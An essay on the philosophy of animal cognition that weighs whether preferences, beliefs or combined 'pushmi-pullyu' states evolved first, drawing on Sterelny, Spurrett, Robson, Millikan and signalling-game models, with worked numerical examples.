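Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugars. The amount of sodium already in the body affects salt receptors, which can make their signals highly ambiguous. Temperature is more complicated still, because people have no single receptor that registers how hot or cold they are. They have separate receptors for cold, warmth and painful extremes, spread unevenly over the skin. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about eight to one on the nose and four to one on the cheeks and chin, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. Something has to combine the signals from all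 these receptors before an overall signal can send an animal to find somewhere warmer.

Getting better information also takes energy, since extra receptors have to be built and run. Bodies are large enough that signals can arrive late or come from the wrong place. If someone loses a finger, the nerves that ran from it to the brain stay active, so the brain can receive signals that seem to come from the missing finger.

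In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett adds that the body isn't entirely free of hostility either. The genes in one individual don't always have the same interests, and most animals of any size have other organisms living in them. In earlier essays, Sterelny says that almost all parasites have genes for manipulating their hosts or suppressing their defences. He describes a parasitic barnacle that chemically castrates and feminises the crab it lives on, which shows that a crab's internal chemistry doesn't always serve the crab.

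The sweetener example is fairly weak evidence against Sterelny, because it concerns what is in the mouth and not what the body needs. The temperature example is stronger. But even if Spurrett is right about all the examples, they show only that selection may favour combining several cues to a need, as the warbler combines several cues to detect a cuckoo. The result could be a more accurate drive. To show that animals have a use for preferences, Spurrett needs to show that accurate drives would still leave a problem unsolved.

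His second reply tries to do this. Even if an animal has perfect information about its temperature, water balance and other needs, the best thing to do may still not be obvious. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated one can drink, or it can eat, since almost all food contains water. Each option also takes time and energy and carries its own risks, some much worse than others. Frequent mild hunger, for example, is far less bad than being eaten once. Spurrett compares this to chess, where both players can see the whole board and still struggle to find a good move.

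Sterelny knows that needs can conflict and that actions have mixed results. His answer is the built-in ranking, so his argument depends largely on how well such a ranking works.

### What a fixed ranking loses

If an animal's thirst always outranks its hunger, it will choose a place with 1 unit of water and no food over a place with 0.9 units of water and 5 units of food. It would make the same choice if the second place had 500 units of food. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

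Whether the animal has made a mistake depends on what water and food are worth to it. If a unit of water is worth w and a unit of food is worth f, the first place is better only when

w > 0.9w + 5f, which means w > 50f

The table shows two cases in which a unit of food is worth 1.

| Condition of the animal | Value of a unit of water | Water only | Water and food | Loss from the fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
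| Moderately thirsty | 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Close to dying of thirst | 60 | 60 | 59 | 0 |

The ranking suits only the animal that is close to dying of thirst. As Spurrett puts it, fixed hierarchies "leave money on the table", because an animal that follows one can't give up a little of one thing to get a lot of another. They may also make the animal easy to exploit. If it always goes where there is most water, a predator can wait for it there.

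A fixed ranking can still be the better design. Suppose that a fraction q of the animal's choices are like the moderately thirsty one, and that the ranking gives the right answer in the rest, such as a choice between 1 unit of water, worth 10, and 5 units of food, worth 5. Suppose also that the machinery for weighing water against food uses energy and time that reduce the payoff of each choice by k. The ranking then does better overall when k > 4q. If k is 0.2, for example, weighing is worthwhile only if more than one choice in twenty is like the moderately thirsty one. Such choices might be rare if water and food were usually in separate places.

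Speed also matters, because an animal that stops to weigh a meal against an approaching predator may be caught before it decides. Spurrett accepts that selection may make some urgent behaviour effectively unconditional, and suggests a helpless infant's first efforts to get food as a possible example. An animal might also switch to fleeing whenever danger passes a threshold, and go on fleeing until it detects that it is safe enough.

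Many animals do seem to switch between broad modes of activity, such as feeding and defending a territory. This makes choosing easier, because the animal has to consider only some of its possible actions at a time. But a foraging animal still has to choose where to forage, and switching modes too early or too late can leave it worse off. Very hungry animals often tolerate risks that well-fed ones avoid, so the switching point is evidently not fixed. Spurrett thinks preferences could help with both kinds of decision, though a patchwork of partial comparisons might be all that an animal's time and brain allow.

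Sterelny does little to answer the empirical question of how often an animal faces choices that a fixed ranking gets badly wrong. In *Important Sources*, Spurrett was puzzled that Sterelny says so little about the economics of choice, given that any animal with many possible behaviours has to make trade-offs between them.

### Rules in place of reflexes

The philosopher Armin Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, objects instead that Sterelny doesn't explain the relative benefits and disadvantages of drives and desires clearly enough. On Schulz's own account, a drive-based organism reacts to the world with behavioural reflexes, while a desire-based one consults explicit states about what it ought to do. The desire-based organism has the advantage that it can follow a rule, so it needn't memorise many connections between situations and actions.

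Suppose an animal is choosing between a place with water and a place with food. It can distinguish five levels of thirst, five of hunger, four amounts of water and four of food, so there are 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400 possible situations. An animal that relied on reflexes would need a connection for each one. An animal that followed a rule could multiply its thirst by the amount of water, multiply its hunger by the amount of food, and go wherever the product was larger. If the water became less nourishing or harder to reach, the animal with the rule could adjust one number, while the animal with reflexes might have to change dozens of connections.

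Rules also have drawbacks. In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a post about his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, Schulz says that decisions based on representations tend to be slower and to take more concentration and attention. He expects them to be worthwhile when the right response depends on more than a few perceptual states, the organism can work it out fairly easily, and the environment changes fairly often. His example is a great ape deciding which coalition to join. The ape might perceive an offer in a huge number of ways, and the right answer changes as the group does, but a good decision may depend on little more than the coalition's size and the ape's rank.

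Most of the advantages Sterelny listed were things that animals with drives can't do. On Schulz's account, an animal with enough reflexes could do nearly all the same things, only less efficiently. This avoids some of Papineau's objections, since it doesn't matter whether seagulls can also acquire new wants or act on two motives at once. But Schulz's account then depends on the comparison of efficiency, and a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether that comparison makes sense. An animal governed by reflexes just reacts, without storing a table of them or looking anything up in it. Reflexes take energy to maintain, but it isn't clear how to compare that energy with the effort of storing and processing representations, or why changing a reflex should take attention. The review allows that Schulz may be right that enough reflexes would be less efficient than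 representations, but he hasn't shown how to measure the efficiency of either.

It is also unclear how far Schulz's argument supports preferences in Spurrett's sense. An animal could rank its actions using a separate value for each action in each situation. In the example, that would take 800 values, twice the number of reflexes they replace. The saving comes from calculating values by a rule, and preferences don't have to be calculated that way. Schulz gives a reason for some animals to have an efficient kind of preference, but animals could have had less efficient kinds first.

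### How much of the dispute is verbal

Spurrett's third reply is that Sterelny has chosen the wrong thing to explain. Spurrett thinks the core of the ordinary idea of desire is motivational strength. An agent wants some things more than others, and when it can't do two things together, it does the one it wants more. Most theories of desire don't require more representation of the world than this, and those that do can leave most of it to beliefs. On Spurrett's view, means-end reasoning adds the ability to simulate the results of an action, which the agent then evaluates in the same way as real ones.

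This seems right about the simplest forerunners of desire, but Sterelny was asking whether animals have states like the ones people mention when they explain each other's behaviour, such as wanting a new roof or a promotion. Both could be right, since represented goals might be recent and rare while states that rank actions are old and common.

Part of the trouble is that the participants don't use "drive" to mean the same thing.

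| Author | What a drive is | What the author contrasts it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sterelny | A signal that the body is out of balance, often felt | A represented goal, fit for means-end reasoning |
| Papineau | A motive that may aim at something outside the body | Nothing sharply different |
| Schulz | A behavioural reflex | An explicit state about what to do |
| Spurrett | Possibly a preference, if it carries strength | A fixed ranking that doesn't encode values |

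Spurrett concedes that if drives represent how strong a need is, or how strongly an animal is motivated to behave in some way, then he and Sterelny are using different words for roughly the same thing. He doesn't think they substantially disagree about this, and the only difficulty he still sees is the fixed hierarchy.

The concession is slightly too generous, because the strength of a need isn't the value of an action. An animal whose thirst is stronger than its hunger still has to choose between two pools. Sterelny's account is also ambiguous about how conflicts between drives are settled, which matters more than the word "drive". If the drives have a built-in ranking, fear beats thirst however faint the fear is, so the animal doesn't have to compare the two. If the strongest drive wins, as he says elsewhere, the animal must be able to compare the strengths of thirst and hunger, which already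 requires a simple common currency. And if both drives contribute to the value of each action, the animal has preferences in Spurrett's full sense, whatever one calls them.

These arrangements would produce different behaviour. Suppose an animal is thirstier than it is hungry, and we gradually add food to the place with 0.9 units of water. If thirst outranks hunger, or if only the strongest drive counts, the animal should keep going to the place with 1 unit of water. If the drives combine, it should switch once there is enough food.

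Whether drives amount to preferences affects whether beliefs could have evolved first. Sterelny describes an animal that has belief-like states but only a hierarchy of drives. If its drives merely override one another, beliefs could have evolved in a creature that had no preferences. But if its drives have strengths that combine to rank its actions, it had preferences all along, and its beliefs may have come later.

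## The case that preferences came first

Calling a combination of drives a preference doesn't explain why animals would evolve a ranking of their actions, or why they might evolve one early. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett answers that preferences "enable efficient action selection." An action, for him, is anything functional that an animal does with its body, including keeping still. Action selection is whatever determines which actions the animal performs, whether a reflex, a hormone or careful thought. It is efficient if it achieves a lot and uses up little, judged by goals such as drinking, mating and avoiding predators.

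### The efficiency argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Actions have many kinds of cost and return, which vary with the animal's condition and surroundings.
2. Many actions compete for the same limbs, energy or time, so performing one means giving up others.
3. Choosing well among them is therefore often difficult.
4. States that attach values to actions, given what the animal detects, can make it easier.
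5. Natural selection can therefore favour such states where the gains exceed the costs.

A trip to a water hole uses energy, body water and time that the animal could have spent on something else. It also exposes the animal to predators, but it may bring a drink, a mate or both. The animal can detect only rough signs of all this, such as a glimpse of water with a predator nearby. Some comparisons are still fairly simple. An animal deciding whether to leave one berry patch for another can compare how quickly each provides calories. It is harder to compare drinking at a safe pool with eating at a dangerous spot where there may also be mates, because each place offers something the other lacks.

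Even an animal with only one opportunity has to decide how to use it. A laboratory pigeon that gets food by pecking a key doesn't peck it all the time. Spurrett points out in *Affording Affordances* that pecking uses energy and time, so it matters when the pigeon pecks, how hard and for how long.

In the fourth step, Spurrett claims only that values are one way to choose efficiently. The neuroscientists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover, who studied how rats trade off different rewards, made the stronger claim that orderly choice requires an animal to represent the utility of all its options on a single dimension. Spurrett's argument also doesn't require values to identify the best action every time, as long as the animal does better with them than without them.

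Accurate values would help, but something has to make them accurate, so this step may only move the difficulty. A footnote in the economist Arthur Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) suggests why moving it could be worthwhile. Robson imagines an individual that may have to choose between any two of N options. With a separate rule for each pair, it needs N(N − 1)/2 rules. With a value for each option, it needs only N values and a way of comparing two of them. For 20 foods, that means 190 rules or 20 values. A new food would require 20 more rules but only one more value.

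Using values saves the most when an animal chooses among many possible actions in changing combinations. An animal that always chose between the same two places would gain nothing from valuing them separately. Values that change with every circumstance can also outnumber the rules they replace, as in the earlier example of thirst and hunger.

### Why calories are not enough

Biologists often score an animal's foraging by the calories it gains per hour. Spurrett (2014) writes in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims* that measures like this have been strikingly successful within limited areas of behaviour, but that biologists have made much less progress in comparing feeding with activities such as finding mates or avoiding predators.

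Suppose a bird has an hour left before dark. It can eat seeds, which provide 300 calories and no water, or berries, which provide 200 calories and 20 drops of water. If a drop of water is worth r calories to the bird, the berries are better when

200 + 20r > 300, which means r > 5

Just after a drink, r may be close to 0, so the bird should eat the seeds. At the end of a dry day, r may be 10, which makes the berries worth 400. The total would then measure the utility of each option for the bird in its present condition, not the energy in the food, even if the unit were still called a calorie.

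No other concrete unit would do better, because what is scarce keeps changing. Spurrett mentions that people who aren't poor are more likely to be short of time than of money when they buy groceries. The right standard is opportunity cost, the value of what an agent gives up by choosing one action over another. The action given up may have had quite different costs and returns, so the scale has to cover every kind of cost and return.

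An animal can also behave as if it used such a scale without having one. Spurrett uses "ultimate currency" for a scale that describes the pattern in an animal's choices, and "proximal currency" for states inside the animal that carry information about values and help to select its actions. If calories per hour predict how a bird forages, that establishes only an ultimate currency. The efficiency argument is about proximal currencies, so it requires a reason to think that such internal states would produce better choices than the alternatives.

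### The conditions on the argument

After considering objections, Spurrett restates his claim in two parts. The first is that preferences help an organism select actions efficiently when its capacities have alternative uses and its environment isn't transparent. The second is that selection will favour preferences when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and the necessary designs can evolve.

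The restriction to alternative uses excludes biological mechanisms that, like a car's air bag, do only one thing and can't interfere with anything else. The restriction on environments excludes animals for which simple cues are reliable enough to make responding to them efficient. The last two conditions take into account animals that would benefit from preferences but lack the resources for them, and animals whose ancestors had no trait that could gradually evolve into preferences.

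One objection, about the resources that preferences require, comes from robotics. Brooks, whose layered controllers Sterelny cites, argued that a robot doesn't need an internal model of the world because it can keep checking the world itself. Others have added that consulting a model would hold up everything else the robot does. Spurrett replies that an animal can't read values off the world. A pool looks the same whether or not the animal is thirsty, but the value of a drink depends on its thirst. Values also take up much less room than a model of the surroundings. A value can be as simple as a stronger or weaker signal in the circuit that would produce the movement.

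Even so, Spurrett doesn't expect real animals to have tidy preferences. Nerve cells usually signal how something compares with a shifting baseline, not its absolute size. As a result, adding a poor third option can shrink the represented difference between two better ones, even though it shouldn't affect the choice between them. He also expects preferences to be spread across the brain, with partial copies that sometimes conflict.

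These qualifications make the argument more believable but harder to test. If an animal chooses efficiently, preferences would explain it, and if it doesn't, one can say that better preferences would have required too many resources. Unless one has an independent estimate of the resources the machinery needs, which Spurrett doesn't offer, the argument can fit either result.

### One body with many uses

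To show why actions compete, Spurrett imagines an animal with a separate body part for every task, such as drinking, putting food in its mouth or scratching its head. An animal built this way that could do everything a pigeon or a dog does would be huge, and it would have many parts that it hardly ever used. Real animals need far fewer parts because they use the same ones for many purposes, but a dog can't walk and scratch with the same leg at the same time. Something has to switch the leg between uses and block attempts to do both at once.

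The imaginary animal would still face some of these conflicts. It could eat and drink at once only if the food and water were in the same place, and all its parts would draw on the same supply of energy. Shared limbs make conflicts more frequent and more urgent, but any animal with one body and several needs will have some. *Postcard from inside the black box* (Spurrett, 2025) describes aspects of action selection as "irreducibly economic", which seems right even for an animal with spare limbs.

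In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington introduced the idea of a final common path, the last point in the nervous system where a competition between incompatible movements can be settled. Its location depends on the movements. Bending and straightening an elbow involve opposing muscles, and fairly simple connections relax one as the other contracts. Tying a shoelace without falling over involves much more of the body, so it has to be coordinated at a higher level. Spurrett therefore warns against looking for a single point that every decision has to pass through. There are many final common paths, some spread out, and their boundaries are blurred.

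Signals for rival movements already meet at a final common path, where one of them blocks the others. If the strength of each signal depended on the movement's expected benefit, the animal would make better movements more often. It would have to register its needs and some present cues, but it wouldn't need a model of the world. Neuroscientists have found something like this in the circuits that direct monkeys' eyes, where activity before a movement varies with the reward the monkey can expect from it.

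However, a final common path can work without values. Spurrett himself mentions a fixed hierarchy of reflexes, a switch between broad modes such as resting and fleeing, and, in a robot, a set of lookup tables. Any of these could stop a leg from walking and scratching at once. The argument from bodies shows that animals that use the same limbs for different actions need some way to settle conflicts between those actions, and that there is a place where preferences could do this. The claim that preferences would do it better than the alternatives still rests on the efficiency argument.

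### Coordinating a body before tracking a world

According to Keijzer's skin brain thesis, early nervous systems coordinated the body's own contractions. This suggests that this machinery could be older than any tracking of the wider environment. In *Moving and sensing without input and output*, Keijzer (2015) contrasts two views of how nervous systems began. On the usual input-output view, they began by connecting senses to muscles or other moving parts, so the simplest nervous system is a single neuron between the two. On the coordination view, which includes the skin brain thesis, the simplest nervous system would be a net of neurons spread over much of the body, like the one in *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish.

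A tiny animal can swim by beating the hair-like cilia on its cells, which is relatively easy to control. Moving with muscle takes more coordination. A balloon-shaped animal can move by squirting out water, but it has to contract a large part of its body while controlling the opening. *The animal sensorimotor organization* adds that sensing could have developed from the same tissue. Contractions change the tension across the body, and so does bumping into something. Cells that responded to tension could therefore register both the animal's own movements and the shape of whatever it touched, before eyes evolved.

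If this is right, it is a problem for the environmental complexity thesis. Rocks, plants and predators make up a complex environment only for an animal that can sense and act on things of that size, so their complexity can't easily explain how animals came to have bodies that can do this. Spurrett's broader version of the thesis avoids the problem because it also covers how an agent's capacities are coordinated with each other. Preferences fit this version well, since they deal with rival uses of the body as well as with changing surroundings. But this version is also less informative, because most of what a nervous system does is coordinate an agent's capacities with its surroundings or with each other.

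Keijzer's proposal supports the case for early preferences only indirectly. A body that squirts water rhythmically needs its muscles to contract at the right times, but it doesn't have to rank anything. Keijzer also calls both views of early nervous systems purely hypothetical at present. Still, his proposal offers a plausible starting point. If the circuits for two movements inhibit each other and the stronger one wins, a mutation that let thirst strengthen one of them in moist air would make the animal more likely to move towards water when it needed to. Another mutation might let signs of danger weaken the same circuit. After enough of these changes, the circuits' strengths could track payoffs well enough to count as preferences, without any new machinery for representing the world.

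There is some evidence that reward systems developed from older systems for controlling movement. Spurrett notes that dopamine, which is involved in reward in many animals, affects movement in nematodes even though they apparently can't learn from rewards. But a modern worm may be a poor guide to early animals. Keijzer mentions that the lineage of the nematode *Caenorhabditis* has lost many genes, and it could have lost abilities too.

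### The ordering argument

In *The Priority of Preferences*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs about the world. Values can guide action without a world model, as they do in computer programs that learn from reward alone. A world model, as Godfrey-Smith also points out, doesn't benefit an animal until it affects what the animal does. Spurrett concludes that the opposite order isn't particularly promising, though he doesn't regard these considerations as decisive.

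An animal with preferences would also be well placed to benefit from beliefs later, because its ranking of options already depends on what it detects. If it became able to store a trace of a predator that had gone out of sight, the trace could lower the value of staying in the open, just as the sight of the predator does. Spurrett, borrowing from Hume, suggests that decoupled representation could have started as the "slave of the preferences".

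The comparison between the two orders isn't quite fair, however, because the animal with only preferences also has senses to inform them and muscles to act on them, while the world model has neither. A fairer comparison would give the world model some simple link to action.

A cleaning robot could store a map of a house and use it both to sweep the rooms in a fixed order and to follow a set route to its charger whenever its battery falls below 10%. The map is stored information that guides more than one kind of behaviour, so it comes close to being a proto-belief. But the robot doesn't rank sweeping against charging by their expected payoff. Godfrey-Smith's animal that can't tell good outcomes from bad, and Sterelny's animal with a fixed hierarchy of drives, would be biological counterparts. So beliefs are useful only if something selects actions, but that something need not be a preference.

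Spurrett also observes that computer science has successful agents without world models, but none with world models that don't affect what they do. This is true, but nobody would have a reason to build the second kind. Engineers could easily build the cleaning robot.

A weaker asymmetry between beliefs and preferences remains. Fixed responses can make good use of a stored state as long as the responses don't compete. For example, a trace of a nearby predator might both silence an animal's mating call and darken its skin. But if the same trace could lead the animal to hide, run or keep feeding, the best response depends on how hungry it is and how far away the nearest cover is, so a fixed response will often be wrong. The more uses a stored state has, the more the animal gains from a mechanism that selects responses by their value. Preferences would benefit from better information too, but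 they can already be useful with only present cues and present needs. Versatile beliefs are therefore unlikely to have developed very far without preferences. This is much weaker evidence about whether the very first proto-beliefs came before or after the first preferences.

Whether beliefs need preferences also depends on how strictly one defines a preference. In *Comment on Spurrett*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) agrees that an animal must prioritise among its opportunities and that there has to be "a functional bottleneck" where they compete, though probably not at one place in the brain. He would rather not argue about whether this competition represents values.

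Whether preferences came first depends on what counts as a preference. If any competition that the better action tends to win counts, then a good fixed hierarchy is a preference too, and useful beliefs require preferences almost by definition. If a preference has to carry the value of an action, as Spurrett says, then some selectors aren't preferences, and beliefs could have started with one of those.

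### What values can do without beliefs

Economists have formally modelled the related question of why natural selection would give individuals a utility function instead of building in the right behaviour. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001) uses a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between options, called arms, whose payoffs follow probability distributions that it doesn't know. In the two-armed version that Robson describes in his survey, the individual makes a large but finite number of choices, and each outcome is a rate of consumption that leads to a certain rate of producing offspring. If the arms are new to the species, selection can't have built in a tendency to choose the right one. But the relation between consumption and offspring stays the same, so selection can build it into a utility function.

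Robson proves that a simple rule of thumb using this utility function, with no beliefs about probabilities, leads to evolutionarily optimal behavior. To see roughly how this could work, suppose an individual tries each arm many times, keeps a running average of the utility it gets from each, and stays with the arm with the higher average. Suppose also that the rate of producing offspring is the square root of the amount of food.

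| Arm | Food on each try | Average food | Average rate of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Risky | 0 or 9, equally likely | 4.5 | 1.5 |

An individual that kept a running average of the food from each arm would settle on the risky arm, while one that averaged utility instead would settle on the steady arm and leave more offspring. It would do so without estimating the chance of getting 9. One could dispute whether the running averages are a kind of belief, but they aren't beliefs about probabilities.

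Real animals can do well at such problems. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits had to choose between two options with unknown chances of success. They gave up some immediate food to learn about the options, and came within 5% of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

It might seem simpler for an individual to count its offspring, since they are what matters in evolution. The trouble is that it has too few of them to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities the other way round. An individual tries each once and then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9,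 so the individual commits to A with probability

4/9 + (1/2 × 4/9) = 2/3

A third of such individuals therefore commit to the worse option. If we count only offspring produced after the trial, the group as a whole averages 14/9 each, compared with 15/9 for individuals born with a preference for A. If the two types started in equal numbers, those born with the preference would be about twice as numerous after ten generations. An inborn value can reflect the experience of many ancestors, more than any individual could acquire in one lifetime.

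Selection can't build in everything, because some facts change too quickly. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good, but only the individual knows where the food is now. Robson and Robalino model this with an individual that chooses which foods to look for and where. If the best places never changed, selection could fix the whole routine. If they change quickly, selection does better to fix how much each food is worth and leave the rest to the individual. This individual knows its chances of finding each food in each place, so its preferences work with something like beliefs. The bandit model is better evidence that preferences can work without beliefs.

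Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that is evolutionarily optimal for every possible distribution must have this same utility function implicit in it. But it is implicit only in the sense that the individual's choices reveal it. In Spurrett's terms, the proof establishes an ultimate currency and leaves open whether there is a proximal one. So the model supports the claim that preferences can be enough for very good choices, but not the claim that an animal needs internal states that carry values.

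### Values that make up for poor beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about food and sex for their own sake when evolutionary success depends only on descendants. Their agent has beliefs, but faulty ones. It makes a single decision, whether to accept an option such as a meal. If it accepts, it succeeds (by surviving long enough to reproduce, for example) with probability p. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability q. It receives a noisy signal of each probability and turns the signals into estimates, P and Q. The crucial assumption is that it has to use the same rule for both signals, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

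Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. It therefore accepts when

P + y > Q

Selection favours the y that gives the agent the best actual chance of success. If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the best y is 0, and the agent needs to care only about the final outcome. Otherwise, the best y is usually not 0. It makes the agent indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are in fact equally good on average.

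In one example, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it judges the two choices equally good, accepting is actually better by 1/6 on average, and the best y is 1/3. The chances of success in this example are as follows.

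| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Also likes the option (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows both probabilities | 55.6% |

The liking makes up for a little under half of what the agent loses through its poor information. Suppose p is 0.4 and the noisy signal about q is 0.6. An agent without the liking mistakenly rejects the meal, because the true value of q is 1/3. An agent with the liking compares 0.73 with 0.6 and accepts.

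Better beliefs would help more, but Samuelson and Swinkels think such beliefs are much harder to evolve. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the connection between carrots and health is. Evolving knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take vastly more trial and error. This seems right, and gives some reason to expect useful values to evolve before extensive knowledge. But a proto-belief can be much simpler than a theory of nutrition. The ability to store a trace of a predator might be no harder to evolve than a liking for carrots.

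The values can also depend on what is in front of the agent. People may have better information about the dangers of a particular hunt than about whether they can safely skip a meal. If the sight of an uneaten steak makes them worse off, they will usually eat a steak in front of them but still heed their doubts about a dangerous hunt. Seeing the steak changes how much they want to eat without giving them new information about nutrition, and it does so where their own judgement is less reliable. This is close to Spurrett's idea of values that depend on what an animal detects.

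In this model, values become more important as beliefs get worse, but only up to a point. In another of the examples, when an agent estimates the advantage of accepting as d, the true advantage averages a + bd, where a and b are positive. The best liking for accepting is then a/b, which grows as the estimate becomes less informative and b shrinks. When b is close to 0, the agent accepts almost regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. At that extreme, a reflex could do everything the value does. A preference is useful only if the agent has some information to weigh it against, and in a creature without beliefs, that information would have to come from present cues.

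Neither model is an argument about whether preferences evolved before beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels begin with an agent that already has both utilities and beliefs, and Robson's proof concerns what a utility function can achieve. In his survey, Robson does assume that utility arose before a high degree of intelligence or rationality, partly because the brain's reward centres are in evolutionarily ancient structures. But by rationality he means how fully an individual maximises its utility using all the information available, so an animal could have very little rationality and still remember where it last saw a predator.

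## The case that belief and desire grew out of a single kind of state

Beliefs and preferences may have developed from a single kind of state that had some of the functions of both. Millikan (1995) describes such states in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* and names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with heads facing in opposite directions. Asking whether beliefs or preferences came first assumes that they began as separate states.

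### The hen's call

One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food, to which her chicks respond by running to her. The call is directive, because its function is to bring the chicks to the food. It is also descriptive, because it can get them fed only if there is food where the hen is calling. It means roughly "come here and eat" and "there is food here now". Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to running, without the chick forming a belief about where the food is, retrieving a desire to eat, and working out from the two that it should run.

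Millikan defines a thing's function as, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are still more of them. A thing may seldom perform its function, as when a person blinks many times for no good reason before a blink keeps something out of the eye. Similarly, a food call that a hen makes by mistake misrepresents the world, but it is still a food call because of what such calls did for the chicks of earlier hens.

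The hen's call is a report and an instruction in one, rather than two separate parts joined together. Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a list of groceries might be either a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if it's a shopping list and in the list if it's an inventory. Neither is much use by itself, since an inventory helps only someone who wants something, and a shopping list helps only someone who knows where to shop. An animal with purely descriptive and purely directive states would have to combine them before it could act. The chick can respond to the call without this ability, so Millikan thinks that states like the call are more primitive than either a report or an instruction alone.

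She adds that organisms often become more complex by turning one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones, so we should expect beliefs and desires to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyu states. This pattern is only a tendency, and the argument from usefulness is stronger. But that argument applies only to purely directive states, such as a goal that an animal doesn't yet know how to reach. Preferences in Spurrett's sense aren't purely directive, because they rank actions given what the animal now detects.

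An animal can also store a pushmi-pullyu state. Millikan mentions evidence that a honey bee has a map of its surroundings and marks the location of nectar on it in response to another bee's dance. If the bee uses the mark only to fly to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation. The reed-warbler's trace of a cuckoo would be similar if it had only one use. Storing information therefore doesn't by itself separate a report from an instruction.

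### How a signal becomes a report or an instruction

Philosophers have studied this separation with signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In the simplest one, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts. Both score 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. They average 1 if they communicate perfectly and ½ if the receiver always chooses the same act.

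Lewis's players were rational and shared common knowledge of their situation. As *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts, the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped both assumptions and showed that natural selection can produce the same kind of signalling. The players' rules spread or die out depending on their effects, so the players don't have to represent any outcome as preferable.

Much like the hen's call, each signal that evolves in this game goes with one state of the world and one act. In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke (2012) describes these signals as seeming to be hybrids of assertions and directives. The payoffs don't make them more like one than the other.

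To break this symmetry, Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, followed Lewis's suggestion that the difference between indicatives and imperatives depends on who deliberates. Deliberation here means any processing of information that leads to an output, so even a cell could do it. Suppose a ground squirrel spots a predator. If the predator is close, the squirrel that calls has to judge the situation, and the others must hide without stopping to think. If the predator is far away, the squirrel can call at once and leave the others to work out what to do. The table shows what the sender and receiver each get if the receiver acts correctly. Otherwise, they get nothing.

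| State | Only the sender deliberates | Only the receiver deliberates | Both or neither deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator close | 1 | 0 (½ in a milder version) | 0 |
| Predator far away | 0 (½ in a milder version) | 1 | 0 |

Each player has sixteen possible strategies. Huttegger proved that if all sixteen are present at the start and the two states are equally common, selection almost always leads to one of two outcomes. In both, the acts suit the states and the right player deliberates each time. The two outcomes differ only in which signal goes with which state. The signal for a close predator is an instruction, because the sender has already deliberated and the receiver only has to act. The signal for a distant predator is a report, because the receiver still has to decide what to do.

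In simulations of the milder version, populations reached one of these outcomes about 80% of the time. In the other runs, one player did all the deliberating, so either every signal was a report or every signal was an instruction, and the average payoff was (1 + ½)/2 = ¾. As the halves in the table approach 1, the difference between reports and instructions matters less, and when they reach 1, the players are back in Lewis's game. The symmetry between reports and instructions therefore breaks when it matters which player deliberates, and a population ends up with both kinds of signal when the player who should deliberate differs from state to state.

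Real ground squirrels fit this fairly well. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the "hawk" call for a ground predator that is already close and the "ground predator" call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that the calls differ in urgency, with one working as an instruction and the other as a report.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. A report should carry perfect information only about the state, and an instruction only about the act. Zollman instead proposed a game with one sender and two receivers who must do different things, which Chen (2025) describes in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*.

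Imagine a lookout helping two hunters, Ann and Bob. If the prey runs left, Ann should chase it and Bob should block its escape. If it runs right, they should swap jobs. Everyone gets 1 if the hunters do the right jobs and 0 otherwise. The lookout can whistle or shout, and can send each hunter a different signal. Two kinds of system work perfectly:

| System | Prey runs left | Prey runs right |
|---|---|---|
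| Reports | Both hear a whistle | Both hear a shout |
| Instructions | Ann hears a whistle, Bob a shout | Ann hears a shout, Bob a whistle |

In the system of reports, a whistle means that the prey has run left, and Ann responds by chasing and Bob by blocking. In the system of instructions, a whistle always makes its hearer chase, but it doesn't indicate where the prey is, because one of the hunters hears a whistle whichever way it runs. A second receiver with a different job makes the two kinds of signal possible. Both systems have a payoff of 1, so the history of the population determines which one it gets.

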